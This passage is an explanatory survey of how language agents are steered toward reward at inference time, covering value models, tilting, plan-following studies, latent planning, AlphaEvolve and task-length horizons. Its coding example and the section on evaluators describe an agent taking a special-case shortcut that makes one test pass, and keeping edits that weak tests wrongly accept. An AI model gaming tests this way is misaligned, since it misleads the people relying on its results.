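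The simpler of two ways to train the network that estimates future reward comes from FUDGE, a 2021 system. The base model writes complete responses, a reward function scores each one, and the network learns to predict that final score from every prefix of the response. Responses that share a prefix can receive different scores, so each score is a noisy target. Minimizing the squared error pushes the prediction toward the average score, which is the expected reward when the base model continues from that prefix.

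The other method, CD-Q, trains the network partly on its own predictions. The target for a prefix is the average of the network's predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities for those tokens. Only finished responses have real scores, and the effect of those scores spreads back to earlier prefixes over many updates. CD-Q can learn from text the base model did not write.

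At run time, the program can tilt each token's probability according to its predicted reward, or it can apply best-of-n to one block of text at a time. Mudgal and colleagues report that the blockwise method reached the same reward as best-of-n on complete responses with up to ten times fewer samples.

A prefix scorer is trained directly on unfinished text, unlike the reward models that Rashid and colleagues criticized. But it estimates the base policy's value rather than the soft value, so tilting on it token by token corresponds to the 1.9% row of the lock table. Mudgal and colleagues prove that their tilt is optimal for an objective that values each token as if the base model will write the rest. They acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than optimizing the complete response.

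### Tests on language agents

Several groups have applied the same idea to whole actions. In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to explore training tasks with Phi-3-mini, a small open model. The search assigned each action a value based on the outcomes that followed it. They then paired actions from the most successful path with the lowest-valued alternatives, and trained an even smaller model to prefer the better action in each pair. At test time, the agent proposes five actions and takes the one this model scores highest, without any search.

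They tested it on WebShop, the simulated shopping site, and on HotPotQA, where the agent answers questions that require combining several facts. The table shows average rewards out of 1. All four agents used the same scorers, which were trained on experience collected with Phi-3-mini.

| Agent | WebShop, alone | WebShop, with Q-value model | HotPotQA, alone | HotPotQA, with Q-value model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
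| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Best-of-5, which samples five complete episodes and keeps the one with the highest true reward, gave Phi-3-mini 0.50 on WebShop and 0.34 on HotPotQA. The stepwise scorer clearly beat best-of-5 on WebShop without access to the true reward. On HotPotQA, the difference amounts to one of the 100 test questions.

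A scorer trained on pairs of complete episodes reached only 0.50 on WebShop, so the step-level labels mattered. The scorer trained on those labels ranked the better action higher in 83% of new pairs on WebShop and 67% on HotPotQA. Each pair contained a good action and the worst available one, so ranking five plausible candidates is probably harder.

QLASS (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) estimates something closer to the optimal Q-value. The agent first learns to imitate expert episodes, then explores a tree of alternatives that branches only in the first few steps. The value of each action is the highest value among the explored actions that follow it, which assumes that the agent will choose well later. A network learns to predict these values, and the agent uses the predictions to choose among sampled actions at test time. All the agents below are based on Llama-2-7B, and the last two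 columns cover kinds of task not seen in training. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of simple science experiments, and ETO is a training method that compares better and worse episodes.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating experts | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Best of six complete episodes | 67.9 | 57.6 | 69.4 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |
| QLASS | 70.3 | 66.4 | 82.8 |

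The gain over ETO is largest on ALFWorld and small on the other two. In one ALFWorld example, the imitating agent cooled a lettuce and put it on the counter as instructed, then opened and closed the fridge until it ran out of steps. QLASS's scorer gave the useless action of closing the fridge a value of 0.10, and QLASS stopped once the task was complete.

Taking the highest value that follows is safe in predictable environments like these. In a random environment, it would credit an action with the luckiest outcome the search happened to find, which is the mistake in the earlier gamble example. Lin and colleagues also compared QLASS with PPO, which scored 29.1 on ALFWorld. This is weak evidence about RL in general, since the agent that Du and colleagues trained with RL did far better there.

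Stronger agents also benefit from this method. In *Best-of-Q*, Biré, Santos and Yuan (2026) tested agents that operate real websites from screenshots. The agent proposes three actions, and a small network picks the one with the highest estimated Q-value. On 590 tasks, this raised success from 38.8% to 55.7% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, from 69.1% to 76.6% for one with 72 billion, and from 82.4% to 88.8% for GPT-4.1. Picking one of GPT-4.1's three proposals at random lowered its success to 72.1%, so the gain came from the scores, not from having more options.

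Biré and colleagues examined a flight-booking task that the small Qwen agent always failed, using GPT-4.1's successful run as the standard. At about half of the steps, the correct action was missing from the agent's proposals. At another 36% it was there and the network chose something else, and only at 14% did the network choose it. So when the correct action was available, the network found it about 27% of the time, which is no better than a random pick from three. (The agent may have had other valid routes, and this was a task chosen because it went wrong.)

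Raising the number of proposals from five to eight did little to help either, with the small agent's success rate going from 53.9% to 54.5%. The researchers attribute this to unfamiliar actions that the network scores badly and to filler proposals such as refreshing the page. Choosing the top score from a larger set is also more likely to select an overestimate.

### What good scores require

All these scorers learn from many practice episodes, which take compute to generate. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares GRPO training on final outcomes alone with a version that also rewards each step, using estimates from repeated trial runs. The step rewards helped when both versions had the same number of updates. But the trial runs used so many tokens that the version with step rewards ended 14.3 points behind at equal token counts. It was 7.8 points behind at equal training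 time.

Outside simulators, an agent may be unable to repeat trials, because it can't unsend an email and try a different one. Researchers have therefore proposed scores that don't require repeated trials, such as the model's own confidence or the similarity between the current state and the goal. *QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler et al., 2026) tested how well 21 such methods rank actions. It compared each method's ranking with the Q-values of a strong reference policy, across four environments and six open models, without training any agent on the scores.

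Simply asking a language model for a judgement consistently beat the more elaborate methods from recent papers, across model sizes and environments. This suggests that many published step scores contain less information about the future than their designers intended, and that a language model's direct judgement is a reasonable place to start.

*QVal* measures only the order of the scores, which is enough for an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. Tilting also depends on the gaps between scores. In the lock, the base policy's Q-values would get a perfect mark for ranking, but tilting on them at β = 0.1 fails 98% of the time.

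### Foresight already in the base policy

A developer may not need a separate scorer if the model has already learned from the outcomes of complete episodes. KL-penalized RL moves a model from a reference policy, πref, toward the exact whole-episode tilt. The trained policy then becomes the base policy for any later steering. Taking logarithms of the exact per-step rule shows where the foresight goes:

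β × log(π(a | s)/πref(a | s)) = (value of taking a in s) − (soft value of s)

The value of taking a here is its expected immediate reward plus the average soft value of what follows. The difference on the right, called an advantage, is how much that value exceeds the soft value of the current state. In the lock, training to the exact tilt raises the probability of the correct first choice from 50% to 97.8%. The logarithm of that ratio, times β, is 0.067, and the soft value rises by the same amount, from 0.311 to 0.378. The trained probabilities therefore account for a reward that is still nine steps away.

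*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li et al., 2026) proves that this equation also holds in random environments, and uses it to score agents without training anything new. The method computes the log-ratio between a released model and an earlier version of it for every token of an episode, then combines these into a single score. On four agent benchmarks with eight attempts per task, choosing the highest-scoring attempt instead of a random one raised average success from 33.1% to 38.8% for a small Gemma 4 model and from 54.7% to 62.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. Three reward models trained for the purpose barely improved on random choice.

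The score also beat AgentPRM, a step scorer trained specifically on one of the tasks. But on AgentDojo, a set of tool-using tasks, both models did better with a single attempt that always took the most likely token than with the score and extra attempts.

The equation assumes that training has reached its ideal endpoint and that the true reference policy is available, but developers rarely release the checkpoint from just before RL. Oh and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong reference by training a small Qwen model themselves on the puzzle game Sokoban. When they used the log-ratio with the true reference to choose among attempts, they found a successful one for all 64 puzzles. With an earlier checkpoint as the reference, this method was only 4.1 points better than random choice. The equation is therefore an approximate guide to what trained probabilities contain, and extracting that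 information can be difficult.

An agent doesn't have to read out its learned estimates of future reward to benefit from them, since it acts on the probabilities directly. Suppose a developer takes the trained lock policy, which succeeds 96% of the time, and adds a short-sighted tilt with β = 0.1. Suppose also that the wrong first choice now brings an immediate bonus of 0.05. Training has made the odds 44 to 1 in favour of the right choice, and the tilt reduces them only by a factor of e^0.5 ≈ 1.6, so the agent still opens the lock 94% of the time.

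A large enough immediate reward can still outweigh the odds set by training. A bonus of 0.5, only half the lock's reward, reduces success to 22%. A bonus of 0.05 reduces it to the same level if the developer tilts ten times harder.

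## Planning inside a single step

An agent can also plan ahead by writing out its reasoning just before it acts. How much this helps a tilted agent depends on the size of a step. If a step is one token, the program scores each token of the reasoning separately. If a step is a whole turn, the model can write thousands of tokens comparing possible futures before the program scores anything. The score may then cover only the immediate result of an action that the model chose for its long-term consequences.

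### A plan and a shortcut

The coding agent from the earlier example can either add a special case, which makes one test pass now, or rewrite the parser, which makes ten tests pass at the next step. Its base policy picked each option half the time. Suppose the agent reasons first. It writes that the failing tests all depend on the parser and that a special case would fix only one of them. It then rejects the special case, lists the functions it needs to change and starts the rewrite, which earns no reward yet.

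Suppose 95% of the base policy's reasoning ends in a decision to rewrite, and the action matches the decision 99.9% of the time. The table shows how often the agent chooses the rewrite under immediate-reward tilting.

| β | No reasoning | Reasoning and action form one step | Reasoning and action are separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tilting | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 27% | 87% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 11% | 83% |
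| 0.1 | less than 0.01% | 0.1% | 4% |

Reasoning keeps a weak tilt from displacing the rewrite, but it does not stop a strong one. It works less well when the whole turn is one step, because the tilt then makes any reasoning that ends in the special case more likely. When the reasoning is a separate step, it receives no reward of its own, so the tilt changes only the final action, which the reasoning has nearly determined.

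A larger step can therefore make immediate-reward tilting more harmful to a plan, but only until the step is long enough to include the delayed reward. If the agent finishes the rewrite and runs the tests before it is scored, the ten passing tests count towards that step's reward, and the tilt favours the rewrite. If the whole episode is one step, immediate-reward tilting and whole-episode tilting are the same.

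Other scores would favour the rewrite even when the agent is just starting it. Its Q-value is 10, compared with 1 for the special case. A reviewer who agrees with the plan would also rate the rewrite higher, but one who only counts passing tests would not. Lowering the temperature also makes the rewrite more probable, because the plan has already made it the more likely action.

The plan can also guide later steps, because it stays in the context that the model reads before each choice. In the earlier example, the agent had to choose the better option ten times in a row to earn a large reward, and with tilting at β = 1 it succeeded about once in 500,000 attempts. If a written plan raises the base probability of each correct choice from 50% to 95%, the agent succeeds 60% of the time without tilting, 26% at β = 1, and 4% at β = 0.5.

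### Whether agents follow their plans

That calculation assumes that the plan influences the agent as much at the tenth step as at the first. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real agents carry out the plans they write. Three recent open models were given the same tasks under several conditions. In one, the model worked as an ordinary ReAct agent. In another, it first wrote a plan, which stayed in its context. In the others, a program enforced the plan, for example by making the agent follow a fixed list of steps or by assigning each subgoal to a separate worker.

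The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the three models. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs, and WebArena and Mind2Web test web browsing.

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in context | Enforced list | Enforced subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 36 | 39 | 54 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23 | 24 | 31 | 35 |
| WebArena | 37 | 37 | 34 | 44 |
| Mind2Web | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

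Leaving a plan in the context without enforcing it made little difference. One reason may be that a ReAct agent already writes a thought before each action, so the "no plan" condition includes some planning. Enforcing the plan usually helped, but dividing the work among separate workers may help for reasons unrelated to foresight.

The agents also often departed from their plans. In runs outside WebArena, they carried out every planned step in order only 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. On ALFWorld, they did so for 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. These rates are rough, because the automatic check agreed only modestly with human annotators, who agreed no better with each other.

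Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake, so it helps to test agents without one. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) compares 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix software bugs, under eight settings, one of which had no plan. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a four-part plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and check the patch. Writing the test is groundwork, since it fixes nothing by itself.

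Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which mostly followed a similar routine without it, and larger for the two DeepSeek models. Removing only the instruction to reproduce the bug also lowered the success rate of all four. With DeepSeek-R1, much of the drop came from badly formatted commands, which may have little to do with planning. Repeating the full plan every five steps raised the success rate of every model.

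This is good evidence that a written plan can improve performance on a long task, but the developers supplied the plan, so it doesn't show that the models' own plans are equally useful. A plan could also mislead an agent. Each model fixed some bugs only when it had no plan, often because with the plan it wrote a faulty test and kept trying to satisfy it. Some of these differences were due to chance, but 4 to 16 bugs per model remained after Liu and colleagues repeated the standard runs and excluded bugs with inconsistent results.

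Other studies report benefits from explicit plans. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) trains a separate planner and reports that agents using the planner's plans do better in fewer interactions. In simulated robot tasks, *Bridging Thought and Action* (2026) finds the most consistent gains when the agent stores its plan in lasting memory.

Keeping the plan is not enough if the agent loses the rest of its history. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) ran Llama-3.1-70B on ALFWorld and had it write a plan early in each task. With the full history, the agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs. When a program cut the history to the instructions and the four most recent messages, success fell to 22.0%, and keeping the plan as well gave 20.7%. The agent apparently needed to know what it had already seen and done.

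Mehta and Datta also measured how much the plan changed the model's internal activations by replaying the same actions and observations with and without it. The difference was about four times smaller at the second action after the plan than at the first. The model's later thoughts could repeat parts of the plan in both versions, so this drop doesn't mean that the model had forgotten it. With a Qwen3 model, the difference grew over time instead.

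### Planning that never appears in the text

A model may also prepare for later text without writing a plan. Researchers call this latent planning, and it matters most when a step is a single token, because the model then cannot write out its reasoning before each choice.

An early study, *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024), found little planning for later tokens in small models. It compared a 124-million-parameter model trained in the usual way with one trained so that errors on later tokens could not shape the computations at earlier ones. The average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with this myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model that could not use earlier computations at all. Most of the useful information in earlier computations therefore seemed to be a by-product of predicting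 the next token. Preparing for later tokens helped larger models more, and on an artificial task that required such preparation, ordinary training succeeded while myopic training failed.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires two causal effects as evidence of planning. A model's internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier text that leads up to it (backward planning). Finding information about a later word inside a model does not prove that the model is planning, because a model that always writes the same word has a predictable future but no need to plan for it.

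In their simplest test, Hanna and Ameisen had models continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so a model has to produce "an" before the noun. Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably produced "an" when it was correct. The researchers found internal features that represented "accountant" before the article appeared. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them when the model had failed made it more likely.

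The results on rhyming couplets were much weaker. After the first line of a couplet, the largest model completed the second with a correct rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the features for a different rhyme, the larger models switched to it about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it more likely. With the steering still applied, the model produced the new rhyme no more often when given the altered line without its last word than it did from the original line.

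Other models can plan further ahead. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, describe an earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the word "rabbit" internally before it wrote a line ending in that word. Suppressing the features for "rabbit" changed the ending to "habit" and altered the words before it. They found that the much smaller Gemma-2-2B chose its rhyme only at the end of the line. It sometimes planned when writing code, though. In one case, it wrote a comma because it was going to write the number 1 eight tokens later. Suppressing the features for that number made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

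Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where 14 open models store an upcoming rhyme. In the largest model of each of three families, they could read information about the rhyme from the activations at the line break, on average eight tokens before the rhyming word. They replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. This redirected the ending 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, at the most effective layer, but had almost no effect in the other models. Those models used the last word of the first line when they generated the rhyme.

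Eight tokens is a tiny part of an agent's episode. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a typical Devstral-small run had about 180 transitions between actions, which would be 9,000 tokens even at 50 tokens per action. The studies cannot rule out longer plans, since a line of verse ends after a few words and the models are much smaller than the best ones of late 2026. But they provide no evidence that latent planning alone could be enough for an agent to complete a long task.

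Ordinary training may do little to encourage this kind of planning. It supplies the correct earlier tokens at every position, so a model never has to continue from its own mistakes. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann et al., 2026) trained a small model to compute several future positions internally before choosing a token. This raised its accuracy on nine-by-nine Sudoku from 12.5% to 35.5%. Adding the same number of positions without training them to predict the future left accuracy at 12.5%, so extra computation alone did not explain the gain. The improvement on mazes was smaller, from 18.5% to 21.5%.

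### Adding simulated futures to each choice

If a model's next choice doesn't reflect enough of the future, a developer can have the model write out possible futures and use them to adjust that choice. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, tested this with a method called Predictive-Decoding. (FLARE, from Wang and colleagues, is a later method of this kind.)

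They first measured how often ordinary generation was myopic. For each problem, Llama-3-8B generated an answer by always choosing the most likely next token. They called this answer myopic if its overall probability was more than 0.01 lower than that of the most likely complete answer they could find. On school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 63% of answers were myopic, including 77% of the wrong answers and 57% of the correct ones.

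This gap is in likelihood, so it is more like the difference between low-temperature sampling and power sampling than a failure to earn reward. More than half of the correct answers counted as myopic, so the model could often solve the problem without producing the likeliest complete text.

Predictive-Decoding then reweights the options at each step:

p(a | s) ∝ π0(a | s) × exp(average probability of the simulated futures that begin with a / τ)

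This is the tilting formula, with τ in place of β and a score that looks several steps ahead. In practice, the program samples several futures and weights each by exp(its probability/τ). It picks one at random in proportion to these weights, takes its first action and then repeats the process. With enough samples, this procedure averages the exponentials, as the soft value does, whereas the formula averages before exponentiating, as tilting on the base policy's Q-value does. A developer can also replace the probabilities with an external reward.

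With Llama-3.1-70B, Predictive-Decoding raised success on ALFWorld from 19.4% to 44.0%, but used about 50 times as much computation as the plain agent. On GSM8K, it raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 71.3% to 78.5%. Taking a majority vote over eight ordinary answers did better, reaching 80.9% with just over a third of Predictive-Decoding's computation. On MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, Predictive-Decoding scored 34.0% and majority voting scored 31.8%.

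A smaller experiment comes closest to comparing immediate-reward tilting with a version that looks ahead. Ma and colleagues scored GPT-3.5's actions by how well the resulting observation matched the goal. On ALFWorld, the plain agent completed 6.7% of tasks. Adding the score without simulating future steps raised this to 7.5%, and applying it after six simulated steps raised it to 13.4%. Scoring without lookahead did no visible harm, but nearly all the benefit came from looking ahead. However, GPT-3.5 was a weak agent, and if the researchers used the standard set of 134 tasks, 7.5% and 13.4% are only 10 and 18 tasks.

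### When the tilt works against the plan

These experiments show that models can plan and that looking ahead can improve their choices, but not that tilting toward immediate reward encourages planning. If the tilt doesn't reward groundwork, any planning has to come from the base policy, and the tilt can undo it whenever a shortcut has a higher immediate reward.

How hard a developer can tilt before this happens depends on how strongly the agent prefers the planned action. If a shortcut earns Δ more immediate reward, tilting divides the odds in favour of the planned action by exp(Δ/β). The planned action remains the more likely one only if:

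β > Δ / log(odds in favour of the planned action)

With Δ = 1 and a base probability of 95%, the odds are 19 to 1, so β must be above 0.34. Raising the base probability to 99.9% multiplies the odds by more than 50 but reduces this lower bound only to about 0.14. Better reasoning therefore gives limited protection, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the odds.

Repeated training can have the same effect as a hard tilt. Suppose the developer tilts whole turns at β = 1, trains the model to imitate the result and repeats the process. If the model initially follows a plan 95% of the time, it follows it 87% of the time after one round, 72% after two, 49% after three and 26% after four. Reasoning that leads to the shortcut also becomes more common, so the model's written plans change along with its actions.

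This objection applies only when immediate reward conflicts with the plan. The tilt doesn't affect earlier planning if the reward comes only at the end, and it can reinforce groundwork that also brings some immediate reward. None of the experiments on written plans also used a strong immediate-reward tilt, so researchers still don't know how often immediate reward and plans conflict in real agents.

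## Feedback from the environment over a long episode

A coding agent doesn't have to predict what an edit will do if it can make the edit, run the tests and undo the change when they fail. Feedback can replace prediction in this way wherever an agent can detect mistakes quickly and reverse them easily.

Suppose a task needs 100 edits, and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If it writes all 100 from a fixed plan without running anything, the chance that every edit is right is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If it runs perfect tests after each edit and redoes the ones that fail, it always finishes, after about 105 attempts on average. Real tests miss some errors. If they catch 90% of the wrong edits, the agent ends up with a working program 59% of the time.

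In all three cases, the agent writes edits equally well and never looks more than one edit ahead. Only the number of uncorrected errors changes, depending on how good the feedback is. A model that just rereads its own work may not find many of its errors. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without some outside check.

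### Keeping only the edits that help

Suppose a program passes 50 of its 100 tests. One in ten proposed edits makes one more test pass, three in ten break a test, and the rest change nothing. An agent that keeps an edit only if more tests pass will pass all 100 tests after about 500 proposals. An agent that keeps every edit loses one test every five edits on average, and its chance of gaining 50 tests in 500 edits is less than one in 10²³.

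This rule is the small-β limit of immediate-reward tilting, applied to a choice between the new and old versions of the program. Although it is completely myopic, it produces an outcome that the base policy would essentially never reach. It works because some single edit always improves the score and the agent can undo edits that don't.

In a different program, 40 of 50 tests pass, and the other ten fail because three modules store dates in the wrong format. Correcting one module breaks five more tests, because the other two can no longer read its dates. Correcting the second breaks another five, and correcting the third makes all 50 pass. The agent rejects the first change every time because it lowers the score from 40 to 35, so the score stays at 40 however long the agent runs. This program is a local optimum, because no single step improves it even though a better program exists.

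Tilting more gently gives the agent some chance of completing the three edits. At β = 1, it keeps a change that breaks five tests about 0.7% of the time. It has to keep two such changes, so even if it proposes the right three edits in a row, it succeeds only once in 22,000 tries. At β = 5, it succeeds about 7% of the time, but it also keeps 45% of the ordinary edits that break one test.

A larger step works better because changing all three modules in one edit raises the score by ten, so the rule accepts it. An agent that wrote each change correctly one time in ten, independently of the others, would need about 1,000 proposals to get all three right together, but a model that understood the problem would need far fewer.

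The agent can also use the content of the feedback. After the first change, the error messages show which modules can't read the new dates, which the agent couldn't learn from the score of −5 alone. A model that reads the messages can work out that two more edits will fix everything, but it can act on this only if the selection rule lets it keep the broken version long enough.

### Mistakes that the agent can't undo

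Restoring an old version of a file is easy, but a deleted file with no backup may be impossible to restore. In the earlier knowledge-graph experiments, single-step agents recovered from only about 5% of their first errors.

*Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a long task into stages and calls it recoverable as long as some continuation can still succeed. The chance of success is then the product of the chances of staying recoverable at each stage. The paper models guidance as reweighting the paths an agent might take through a stage, which has the same form as tilting. Guidance multiplies the odds of staying recoverable by the average weight it gives recoverable paths, divided by the average weight it gives the other paths.

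An unguided agent with a 90% chance of staying recoverable at each of 20 stages succeeds 12% of the time. If the guidance gives recoverable paths twice the weight of the others, the odds at each stage rise from 9:1 to 18:1, and the agent succeeds 34% of the time. If it gives them half the weight, success falls to 1.8%.

The paper concludes that stronger guidance amplifies whichever effect is already there. Under exponential tilting, stronger guidance can also reverse the effect. Suppose every recoverable path scores 1, while one in ten of the unrecoverable paths scores 3 and the rest score 0. At β = 2, the recoverable paths have the higher average weight, 1.65 against 1.35. At β = 0.5, which is a stronger tilt, the unrecoverable paths have the higher average weight, 41 against 7.4. So a developer who finds that a gentle tilt helps can't assume that a stronger one will.

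Too much advance planning can also hinder correction. On a benchmark of real terminal tasks, the same researchers found that instructions covering only the first few stages could work better than a complete workflow.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows how far a loop of proposals and tests can go. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, a user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and provides an evaluator, which is code that runs any version of the program and returns scores. The system then repeats four operations:

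1. It draws a parent program from a database, along with some other earlier programs for inspiration.
2. It shows these and their scores to a language model, which proposes changes to the parent.
3. It runs the changed program through the evaluator, often starting with easy test cases so that it can drop bad versions early.
4. It stores promising versions in the database.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best, which came from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve found the new method by improving a program that searches for such methods, over 15 successive mutations. The evaluator ran each version of the program from several random starting points and recorded the lowest number of multiplications reached and the share of starting points that reached it. That share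 can rise well before the lowest number falls, so small improvements still improved the score.

On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. At Google, it found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.

The evaluator scores each program on what it does now, not on what later versions might achieve, so selection is myopic in that respect. But the database goes beyond per-step tilting, because AlphaEvolve keeps many programs and can go back to any of them, whereas a tilted agent chooses only among the next options from its current situation. The database's storage rules draw on two older methods for preserving variety. MAP-elites keeps the best program of each kind even if other kinds score higher, and the other method lets separate populations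 evolve side by side. In the date-format example, a version that passes only 35 tests could survive as the best of its kind and become the parent of the next version.

The steps are also large. One proposal can rewrite many lines of code, and a program may run for hours before it receives a score. In many of the mathematics problems, the program was itself a search method with a time limit, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far, so its score reflected the result of a whole search.

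Novikov and colleagues tested how much accumulating programs helps by giving the model the same initial program every time, which makes the method similar to best-of-n. The results were significantly worse on both problems tested, matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central one. But the researchers did not test a version that keeps only the best program, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of building on earlier work from that of keeping a varied database.

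A method like this needs an evaluator that can run automatically many times. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on the system, compares the evaluator to the fitness function in natural selection. The loop improves whatever the evaluator measures. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench come from weak tests or leaked training data. An agent that keeps any edit those tests accept would collect the same false successes.

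### From step accuracy to task length

If an agent can't correct its mistakes, small differences in accuracy have large effects on long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for this. If each step succeeds with probability p, then t steps in a row succeed with probability p^t. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives the longest task that the agent can finish at that rate:

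H = log s / log p

At even odds, s is 0.5, and the formula gives:

| Step accuracy | Steps at even odds of success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 139 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,932 |

When step accuracy is already high, halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can finish. Steering that raised step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would barely change the score on a single-step test, but the agent could finish tasks twice as long. The tilt can produce this gain without foresight, as long as it favours the correct step.

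The formula assumes that every step has the same accuracy, that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. Feedback relaxes the last assumption. In the example with 100 edits, tests that catch 90% of errors raise the effective accuracy from 95% to about 99.5%, and the task length at which the agent has even odds of success rises from 14 edits to more than 130.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether real models satisfy the first two assumptions. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge, and it requires no planning because each word determines the next step.

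Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet the best, Qwen3-32B without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but the model's accuracy at the start was well above that. Larger models lasted longer. Looking up words and adding pairs of numbers were easy separately, so the difficulty was keeping track of the total while doing both.

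Accuracy fell partly because the models' own earlier mistakes were in their context. Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more errors the models made. Several models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but they too got worse when it contained errors. This effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, is another case of models continuing the pattern in their context.

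Errors are therefore not independent, and the formula can be too optimistic about long tasks. The models received no feedback on whether their totals were right. The error-free history shows roughly what would happen if the environment fixed each mistake as it occurred. Each fix would repair the total and also remove a bad example from the context.

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest this may be because RL trained the models to pursue success instead of continuing a pattern, and because the software removes old reasoning from the conversation, so the models handle each turn without seeing it. Asking models to check their earlier totals worked less well. It helped the Gemma models at first but filled their context, and the Qwen models often made new mistakes while checking.

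Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than about six numbers. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers at 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models are from 2025, and keeping a running total is much simpler than most agent tasks.

There is some evidence of self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. The researchers read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that the agent was repeating earlier mistakes in roughly 48% of them on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a test for general assistants. These figures are probably an upper limit on self-conditioning, because an agent might also repeat a mistake if it never knew how to do that part of the task.

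### How long a task agents can finish

The most widely used measure of long tasks is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length at which an agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a five-hour horizon does not indicate how long the agent itself runs.

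| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| o3 | about 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week |

The o3 figure comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Both Claude figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), appeared on November 20. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and shows recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, finishing tasks that take a person about a week.

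The time horizons of individual models are uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because the tests then contained few tasks that long and METR had to guess how long some of them take people. METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that systematic errors in the human times could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

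Each doubling of the time horizon does not represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

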